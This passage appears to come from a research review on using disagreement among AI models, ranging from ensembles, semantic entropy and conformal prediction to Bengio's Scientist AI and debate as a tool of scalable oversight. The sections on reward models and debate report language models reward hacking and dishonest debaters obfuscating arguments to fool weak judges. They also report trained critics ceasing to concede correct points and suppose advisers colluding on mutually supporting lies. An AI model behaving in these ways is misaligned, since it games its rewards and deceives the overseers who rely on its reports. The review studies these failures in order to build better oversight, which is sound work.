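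If discussion makes answers to a particular kind of question more accurate, the system can act on the vote taken after discussion and keep the earlier vote as a record. The designer can check this by scoring both votes on questions with known answers. Discussion is more likely to be worthwhile when models have different evidence. In experiments by Li, Naito and Shirado, groups did much better once the agents disclosed all their facts. When the models have all read the same question, a vote on their first answers takes little computation, and discussion has rarely done much better.

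The record also prevents double counting. If three copies agree after a discussion, their first answers show how many reached that answer on their own.

### Keeping a set of possible answers

When models discuss a question, their stated probabilities can show doubts that are not visible in their votes. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to decide whether a system should act or ask a person. They tested three models on 4,158 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of them, and in 23.9% of these cases all three ended up choosing the same wrong answer.

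In their method, every model gives a probability for each option, and the system averages them. The designer then takes a separate set of questions with known answers and finds a cut-off that the right answer's average probability reaches at least 95% of the time. For each new question, the system keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends the list to a person, and if none remain, it sends the whole question to a person for review.

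If new questions come from the same source as the old ones, the list will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. This guarantee applies to questions overall, not to any particular question or to the cases in which only one option remains. It also requires the designer to choose the round in advance, so it doesn't apply if the system stops as soon as it has a single option.

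After the last round, the method flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones by keeping more than one option. A person would therefore have to check about 1,600 of the 4,020 unanimous answers, and the error rate would be about 4.3% among the rest, compared with 14.6% among all 4,020. Whether this is worth the labour depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

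The method's results varied widely by subject. In law, the right answer often had such a low average probability that the cut-off had to be about 0.003. The system kept almost seven of the ten options on average and flagged 97.5% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 95.9% of the right ones, so a flag gave the reviewer little information beyond the fact that law questions were hard. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous wrong answers.

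A much simpler rule, referring every question on which the leading option's average probability was below 0.95, did nearly as well overall. This referred 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The more complicated method, however, gives the reviewer a list of plausible answers, with a known chance that the right one is on it.

### Learning when to overturn a majority

He and colleagues try to correct the group's answer without asking a person. In their experiment, the three models still split 2–1 on 686 questions after discussion, and the minority was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Always siding with the minority would therefore make the system much worse. The difficulty is recognising when the minority has found something the others missed.

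A small statistical program, trained on records of the discussions, estimates how likely the minority is to be right and overturns the majority only when this probability is high enough. It uses 22 measurements, such as how often each side changed its mind, whether the minority kept to its answer, and whether the minority introduced new arguments. Eight of the measurements come from GPT-4o, which assesses the quality of the reasoning without seeing the correct answer.

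The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, a net gain of 30 right answers that raised accuracy on all 1,754 questions by 1.71 percentage points. When He and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to read the discussions and choose a side, it corrected 70 wrong majorities but overturned 94 right ones, lowering accuracy by 1.37 points. The program did better because it intervened less often. Most of its gain came from the record of who changed position and who supported whom, and it still gained 1.43 points without the GPT-4o assessments.

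The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same results they used to measure success. With the best single threshold for all the sets, the gain was 1.08 points. The program was most useful for school mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were right. When a minority points out an arithmetic error, the disagreement is fairly easy to see in the discussion. On common-sense questions, where several answers can sound reasonable, the program made three correct changes and two wrong ones.

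## Systems built to keep several hypotheses

He and colleagues' program can use only the disagreements that remain after a discussion. A designer can instead build a system that holds rival hypotheses from the start and measures how much they conflict. This measurement helps because a probability of 0.5 alone doesn't show whether gathering more information would settle the question.

### Uncertainty that more information could remove

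Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more information could remove it and aleatoric if it couldn't. Suppose two models estimate the chance that a drug will help the next patient. Long records show that an old drug helps half of all patients, but nobody can predict which half, so both models estimate 0.5. For a new drug, one model might estimate 0.9 and the other 0.1 because they rely on different theories. The average estimate is 0.5 for both drugs, but a small trial would provide much more information about the new one.

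An ensemble can separate these cases by using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The disagreement in the ensemble is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

disagreement = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

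| | Members at 0.5 and 0.5 | Members at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

If one of the two theories is right, learning which one would remove an average of 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the next patient. The other 0.47 bits would remain because even under the right theory, the less likely outcome has a 10% chance. If the new drug helps one patient, the theory behind the 0.9 becomes nine times as likely as the other. Weighting the members accordingly raises the average prediction to 0.82 and reduces the disagreement from 0.53 to 0.21 bits.

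Resolving the disagreement is useful only if it could change what the system does. If giving a useless drug and withholding an effective one each cause 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.5 whatever the doctor does, and learning which theory is right cuts it to 0.1. If giving a useless drug is ten times as harmful, the doctor should withhold the drug even if it has a 0.9 chance of working, because the expected harm is 1 from treating and 0.9 from withholding. In that case, a trial that only showed which theory was right would not change the doctor's decision.

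The calculation is only as reliable as the members. Two models that haven't read a patient's file may both output 0.5, so their disagreement is zero even though reading the file would help. Two models with the same blind spot may both output 0.99 and be wrong. Kohli's nine judges amounted to about two effective votes, which suggests that shared blind spots could be common.

### Training models to differ

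The simplest way to get rival hypotheses is to train several networks from different random starting values, sometimes with a different random resample of the data for each. They all learn to fit the training examples but may give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. If they do, the training data probably didn't determine the answer. This approach dates from 2017, and *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) still calls it the standard one for epistemic uncertainty. Training a large model several times takes a lot of compute, so the ensemble in that paper is three copies of a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

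Networks trained from different starting values don't always learn different rules. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, all the networks may learn to identify the animal by the ground. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method for data that fit more than one rule. A network first learns several sets of predictions at once, which must all be right on the training photos but as unrelated as possible on a second, unlabelled collection that includes cows on beaches. One set may then depend on the animal's shape and another on the background. A person then labels a few of the new photos, and the system keeps the set that fits those labels best.

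The method therefore preserves disagreement only until there is enough evidence to resolve it. It performed substantially better than earlier methods when the data fit many different rules. But it needs examples from the setting where the system will work, and if no cow in the second collection stands on sand, the competing rules will give the same answers. The tests are from 2022, so they can't show how well the method would work on the large language models of 2026.

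### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which became prominent in 2024, measures how much one model's own answers conflict, and that model needs no extra training. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the method. The designer samples several answers to a question, uses a second model to check which answers imply each other, and groups those together. Each group's share of the answers is treated as its probability, and the semantic entropy is the entropy of these probabilities. For example, if a model dates a treaty to 1763 in six samples out of ten, to 1783 in three and to 1793 in one, in various wordings, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. The maximum for ten samples is 3.3 bits, when all the answers differ in meaning.

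The grouping rule can treat compatible answers as conflicting. "Dengue" implies "viral infection", but "viral infection" doesn't imply "dengue", so the strict rule puts the two diagnoses that Chang and Chang's models gave into different groups. If half of a model's samples said "dengue" and half said "viral infection", the semantic entropy would be one bit.

Long answers need to be grouped differently, since two essays rarely imply each other. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes one claim at a time and sorts 25 new samples by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. To save computation, researchers have trained small programs called probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity. By 2025, semantic entropy had become a baseline for newer methods. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, compares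 its probes with it.

Low semantic entropy is weak evidence that an answer is true. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, a subset of a model's fabrications that tend to change from sample to sample. If the model repeats the same error in every sample, the entropy is zero. Ding's test of GPT-4.1 showed that such errors can be common on hard questions.

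Semantic entropy also doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A model that assigns the correct probabilities to a fair coin toss will still output "heads" in about half its samples and "tails" in the rest. To measure the removable uncertainty, a designer would need several models and the subtraction described above.

### Reward models that lower the score when they differ

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors and earn high scores for poor responses, which is called reward hacking. To reduce this, researchers since 2023 have tried using several reward models and lowering a response's score when the models disagree about it.

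Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual rules from one formula:

cautious reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each reward model's score, and β controls how closely training holds the language model to its original behaviour. Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 8, 8 and 2, and all give response B a 5. Averaging favours A, 6 to 5, while a worst-case rule favours B, 5 to 2. The formula always gives B a 5, but it gives A about 5.6 when β is 10 and 3.1 when β is 1, so A ranks higher only in the first case. The formula approaches the plain average as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks, so the reward needs to be more cautious when the language model has more freedom to change.

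Choosing among finished responses raises a similar problem. If a model writes 100 responses and the system keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, there are 100 chances for the reward model to overrate a bad response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score before choosing.

The evidence that such caution works is mixed. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combined disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement among human raters and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, though in simulated decision and robot-control tasks, not in language models. *Pessimism's Paradox* found that training a reasoning model conservatively on fixed data can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns from new responses. The caution in that experiment came from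 keeping the model close to its original behaviour, so the result doesn't count directly against ensembles.

Worst-case scoring can also reject a good response because one reward model scored it too low. Response A may be the better one, and its score of 2 may be a mistake. Adding reward models can lower the minimum but never raise it. No setting of β corrects an error that all the reward models share. If all three learned from the same ratings to overvalue long answers, they may all give a long, bad answer an 8, and the formula then returns 8.

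### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to base a whole AI system on rival hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this "Scientist AI" as a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part proposes theories and gives each a probability based on how well it fits the data and how short it is. Bengio's earlier *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests starting probabilities proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the theory's length in bits. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one is about 1,000 times as likely.

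A second part answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's probability. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives an action a 0.8 chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The system reports 0.4, and a guardrail with a limit below that blocks the action. A network trained in the ordinary way could settle on either theory, and if it settled on the second, it would report no danger.

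Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design. A Predictor can estimate the answer directly, or an Explainer can first suggest statements that bear on it, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is, and how likely the answer is if the statement is true, and averages the results. The training data record "this person claimed X" separately from "X", so that the Predictor doesn't treat a falsehood as fact because it is repeated across the internet. The finished system keeps many hypotheses but, depending on a threshold, may return one probability with the statements behind it or withhold an answer.

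Much of this remains to be built. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it, and their accuracy guarantees assume enough data and computation. Because nobody can list every theory and average over them all, the 2025 paper proposes training a neural network to approximate the average. According to the paper, such methods had so far handled only short theories in narrow fields.

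The averaging can be hard for an ordinary language model. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Pro had to infer the properties of a simulated protein from two experiments. It set up the problem correctly, ruled out doing the exact calculation, and named a suitable approximation based on random sampling. But using reasoning alone, it didn't come close to the right probabilities.

Critics also ask whether the full design would work better than a handful of ordinary models. One participant in an online discussion of *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* argues that networks trained from different starting values are already a small sample of the plausible theories. But a small sample can miss unlikely theories that predict a disaster. If those theories have a combined probability of 1%, ten theories drawn at random will include none of them about 90% of the time.

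The same participant doubts that listening to such unlikely theories would help, because one of them will always be something like "anything humans don't understand is harmful". A system that stopped whenever any such theory predicted harm would never act. Averaging avoids this, since a theory with a probability of 1% adds at most one percentage point to the estimated probability of harm. But if the system stops only when that estimate exceeds 5%, a 1% theory can't stop it on its own, even when the theory is correct.

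Doing nothing can also cause harm. Another participant replies that an early system can be allowed to freeze when it is unsure, as long as it isn't in charge during an emergency, such as a fire on an aeroplane. But the participant expects programmers to reduce the system's caution until it becomes useful. The 2026 design addresses part of this problem because its guardrail compares the danger of giving an answer with the danger of withholding it.

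Some objections would remain even with unlimited computing power. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that only observes can't learn what causes what, because the same correlation fits several causal theories. A reader replied that simple assumptions, such as that causes come before effects, help. The training data would also include the results of experiments people have run. Where these don't decide between theories, the system should keep the ones that still fit, and somebody else has to run an experiment that would decide.

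No one can be sure, also, that the stated probabilities match everything the network has learned. Bengio and colleagues accept that it may hold information it can't express in words. They also say the system isn't guaranteed to find the moral truth, so its probabilities would be much less well supported on contested moral questions than on medical ones. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio argues that the new architecture need not cost more than current ones. Critics reply that frontier models are improving so fast that the architecture may arrive too late to matter.

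### Disagreement that no fact would settle

Members of an ensemble can also conflict when all the facts are known. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses incommensurable options, where neither is better but they aren't equal either. The usual test is to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice. If two holidays were equal, a small discount on one hotel would settle it, so if the choice is still open after the discount, the holidays weren't equal.

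Most AI agents combine their objectives into one score with fixed weights, so they can only find a winner or an exact tie. Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it prefer an option only if every model ranks that option first. Suppose an agent is comparing Lisbon, which scores 8 for value and 5 for architecture, with Barcelona, which scores 5 and 8. A model that gives value a weight of 0.55 and architecture 0.45 ranks Lisbon first by 6.65 to 6.35, while one with those weights reversed ranks Barcelona first by the same margin. The agent therefore reports a hard choice. If a small discount raises Lisbon's value score to 8.2, the second model still ranks Barcelona first and the choice remains hard. If the score rises to 9, both models rank Lisbon first, so the agent prefers it.

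Subtracting the entropies would count this conflict as removable uncertainty, but no fact about either city would remove it. A designer therefore has to record whether the members disagree about the facts or about what matters. It makes sense to run a test in the first case and to ask the person taking the holiday in the second.

Wang hasn't built the system and expects it to be slower and need more resources than one that uses a single score. It would also be unsuitable for fast decisions, since a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. The range of weights the designer chooses largely determines how often the agent is undecided. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, it would find many choices hard, and with weights from 0.49 to 0.51, almost none. When a choice is hard, the agent can ask a person or pick at random. People can also reconsider what they want,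 but Wang doubts that current agents can revise their own objectives in this way and isn't sure they should be allowed to.

### Competing views inside one model's reasoning

A single model may already contain something like an ensemble. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, often with phrases such as "wait" and "another possibility". Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models simulate a conversation between different perspectives, and that this is part of why they reason well.

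The team collected the reasoning of two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems and had Gemini-2.5-Pro label it. After a correction for length, QwQ's reasoning was 29 percentage points more likely than that of a related model without reasoning training to contain conflicting perspectives, and 34 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. In DeepSeek-R1's work on one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five perspectives, including that of a sceptic who rechecked assumptions.

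The team tested whether the conversational style improves reasoning by giving a smaller model number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 (one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). When they strengthened a pattern of internal activity typical of expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the pattern made conflicts of perspective more frequent, but it also made the model check its work and backtrack more, so the extra checking may explain much of the gain.

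The labelling alone also doesn't justify calling a model's reasoning a "society". On transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, a similar procedure assigned roughly three quarters of the words to the right speaker. This shows that Gemini can separate real speakers, but it doesn't show that one model's reasoning contains any. The perspectives in a chain of thought come from the same network, and each is influenced by the text before it, so five of them shouldn't be counted as five independent votes. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), the same team calls the output of today's reasoning models "a single conversation" and recommends deliberately designing conflict into AI systems.

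Visible reasoning can still be useful to keep. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence, its reasoning included the option of adding "deep-seated" and the objection that the original didn't contain that idea, so the final version left it out. Saving only the final sentence would lose both the option and the objection.

A chain of thought that shows no conflict is much weaker evidence that the model had none. The models in *Silent Arbitration* often didn't mention the conflict between their personas, and the models that Batra and colleagues tested had often settled on a new answer before writing any reasoning for it. Written conflict can also mislead, because training that rewards right answers may teach a model to write "wait" even when it has no real doubt.

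Asking a model about the same thing in separate conversations can expose conflicts that no single chain of thought contains. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven frontier models this way. Suppose a model gives a news source a 0.7 chance of being careful, and gives the source's report a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. These answers imply that the report has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 chance of being true. If the model gives 0.6 when asked directly, its judgments conflict.

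GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The other five models had larger gaps, which grew on questions that combined several claims and described the evidence only in words. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed direction when Potash reworded the question, so averaging several answers would reduce them. More of Gemini's gaps stayed the same under every wording, and asking again would not remove those.

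A large gap was a useful warning sign in every model. The direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the gap was large as when it was small. But a large gap doesn't show which answer to trust. Gemini's direct answer was usually worse than its combined answer, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the combined answer was worse.

Longer reasoning didn't make a model more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and three of the less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. Potash spent $4 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 on Grok 4.7 for the same 1,590 prompts, and GPT was significantly more consistent.

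The check needs no answer key, but a question with three possible explanations takes seven separate calls, one for the direct answer and two for each explanation. Like every method that looks for disagreement, it can also miss errors that are consistent with each other. A model that wrongly trusts a careless source can give three wrong probabilities that fit together perfectly.

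## Experiments in which a judge oversees disagreeing models

When a model makes the same mistake consistently, someone else has to find it, and that person often knows less than the model. Adversarial debate is one way to help them.

### How a weaker judge could decide between stronger debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a debate game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so an agent can gain by exposing its opponent's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

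Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument, which each debater steers towards the other's weakest point, and doesn't have to hear every argument about every destination. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell which opening move is best, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

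A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice tells the judge how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob disputes her total. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice must also say how many of the primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half again, and so on. After about 20 rounds, Alice is making a claim about a single number, which the judge can test.

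Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a short proof, which is enough for problems in the class NP. If the same judge watches two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class. PSPACE includes working out who should win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The authors call this an analogy, because real debaters don't play perfectly and human judges aren't algorithms.

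Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A small image classifier acted as the judge and saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit in advance. The debaters could not fake a pixel, whereas a debater using words can make false claims.

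In the holiday debate too, Alice is held to her first answer, Alaska. If she had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, since Bali had already beaten Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural in a discussion where people learn from each other, but they have in mind agents already trained to open with their best answer. Their agents may also choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. But in many later experiments, researchers assigned the debaters opposite sides, so one had to defend a falsehood.

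### What must hold for honesty to win

The judge has to recognise a good refutation. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, so if Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's refutation may need premises that the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and they leave the question of whether people are above it to experiments. They suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still changing with every statement when the debate ends, the debate hasn't settled the question.

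The debaters need to be about equally able, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Training one model to play both parts helps. But Bob must also be able to find the lie, which he can do in the prime-number game by counting the primes himself. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can turn an easy question into a set of claims that nobody can check. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a mistake without knowing where. If one of its 100 steps is false and Bob can challenge only one, a random guess will succeed 1% of the time. Barnes had already reported such arguments in 2020, in experiments where people debated physics questions.

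The original theory avoids this problem by assuming a very powerful honest debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that this debater must be able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Its own method needs much less computation, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument, which removes the advantage of following a single line of argument.

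Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's task instead. Alice breaks her argument into claims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins, so he can defeat a confusing argument just by doubting it, using about as much computation as Alice.

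Some correct arguments also lose. Suppose a proof has 100 independent steps. If each step has a probability of 0.999, the whole proof has a probability of about 0.90. If Bob gives each step 0.99, that falls to about 0.37, and Alice can hardly show that any one of his figures is unreasonable. The method therefore accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. A programmer could make the case for a piece of code more stable by supplying many tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. The definition of stability led to an error in the first version of the main theorem, and the 2026 version corrects it.

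### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In the first experiments with text, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave human judges one- and two-turn debates about long reading passages, but the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) allowed longer debates in which the judges could ask questions and the debaters could quote the passage. Judges were more accurate with these debates than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges did better than model judges in every format.

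In both of these successes, the judge could not see the passage, so the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting the relevant lines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review from Google DeepMind, reports that when nothing was hidden, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. Training debaters against each other raised judges' accuracy by about 4%. Consultancy was also easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the experiments that favoured debate made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

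### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model acted as critic. Neither was assigned a side, so the critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model, with no information hidden from it, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only the solver.

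The team scored the judges by averaging their accuracy on correct solutions and their accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning behind correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the solutions themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in score from debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
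|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge would work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. With only five pairings, the study can't separate the effects of the critic's advantage, the judge's checking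 and the models' general ability. The 14-point gain on code shrank to 7.3 points when the team used a simpler prompt.

Debate helped mostly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. In the pairings where debate helped, judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection rate for right answers hardly changed. Almost all of this benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For a single verdict on a checkable task, a designer can therefore ask one independent critic for one critique instead of running a full debate.

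### One, two or three turns in training

Judges' verdicts can also serve as training rewards, which was the original purpose of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The reward did not depend on the correct answers, so the team could use them to measure how training was going.

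Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half the gap. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than the extra two points. Developers with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

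The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words.

| What the weakened judge read | How training went |
|---|---|
| One turn: the solution | The judge's verdicts became unreliable soonest, and the solver's accuracy suffered most |
| Two turns: the solution and a critique | Better on both measures |
| Three turns: the solution, a critique and a rebuttal | Best on both measures; the solver nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and two turns |

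The rebuttal did not help the normal judge, which is consistent with what Elasky and colleagues found. An extra turn may be worth adding only when the judge can't work much out for itself. All of these results come from mathematics problems with a definite final answer. Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, so any such system needs testing against known answers.

### Letting the advisers resolve their disagreement

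In all these debates, the judge must choose between conflicting arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the models could do better by settling the conflict themselves. Its method, Disagreement Resolution, borrows from human mediation. Two models act as advisers and give different answers with reasons. In each turn, both look for the crux, which is the premise, step or subquestion on which their disagreement depends. Each then reconsiders its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads it and gives the final answer.

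One adviser might defend the function that returns zero for a list of negative numbers by saying that its loop visits every element, while the other says that its starting value is wrong. Both statements are true, and settling the disagreement requires checking what the function does when every number is negative. If the first adviser works through the list −3, −5, it has a good reason to concede. In an adversarial debate, it would have to keep defending the code.

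The team chose 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers had initially been right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, neither adviser could change its answer. In another comparison, the judge read two reports from advisers that never saw each other's work.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
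|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate reports | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of advisers, judge and question set. With debate, the judges scored 49.2%, about what they would have scored by picking between the two answers at random, so the arguments gave them almost no help in choosing. If the judges had known which adviser was better and always followed it, they would have scored slightly higher than with Disagreement Resolution.

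To test whether this result came from the weaker adviser simply giving way to the stronger one, Jiang and colleagues removed questions until each adviser was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in eleven of twelve combinations, usually by 8 points or more, so the advisers must have been responding to something in each other's reasoning at least some of the time.

The benefit depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges scored an average of 6.3 points higher than they did after debate, while the two stronger groups of judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. A short calculation explains why. Suppose the advisers reach agreement with probability a, their agreed answer is right with probability r, and a judge choosing between two conflicting arguments is right with probability q. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer,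 then

accuracy after Disagreement Resolution = a × r + (1 − a) × q

Accuracy after debate is q, so the gain from agreement is a × (r − q). Agreement helps if the advisers' joint answer is right more often than the judge's own choice would be. If r is 0.63, agreement helps a judge who can only guess and harms one who would pick the better argument 70% of the time. A designer can measure r and q on past questions.

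### When the advisers agree on a wrong answer

The judge provided almost no check on the advisers. The advisers agreed in 607 of the 619 discussions that GPT-4o-mini judged, and it accepted their answer 605 times, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on theirs. The published scores imply that at least 35% of those agreements were on the wrong answer. Each time, one adviser had started with the right answer and given it up. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on the result.

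The advisers' stated confidence gave little warning of their mistakes, because it was nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The team converted "high", "medium" and "low" confidence to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and measured the squared error. A model that always gave "high" would score 0.06 when it was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 scored 0.07 to 0.09 when they ended a turn with the right answer and 0.50 to 0.55 when they ended it with the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues attribute successful agreement to good calibration, but the scores would be much the same if the models had always given "high".

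The experiment also leaves out questions on which both advisers start with the same wrong answer. This may happen often in practice because models share so many errors, and a method that begins with a disagreement can't detect these shared errors.

The most important assumption Jiang and colleagues make is that the advisers are honest, meaning that they follow their instructions and reason in good faith. They argue that debate is just as vulnerable if this assumption fails, but that understates the difference between the two methods. The debates in their experiment used untrained models with fixed answers, whereas the original debate proposal uses a zero-sum reward, so each agent gains by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty and decided against it. Nobody can define honesty precisely enough to measure it, so the agents could learn to tell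 lies that support each other.

In the training experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. Early in training these critics often conceded, but by the end they rarely did, because conceding lost them reward. Training also overrode a harmful instruction. When the team told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction, with or without a critic. A model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that was only instructed to give wrong answers.

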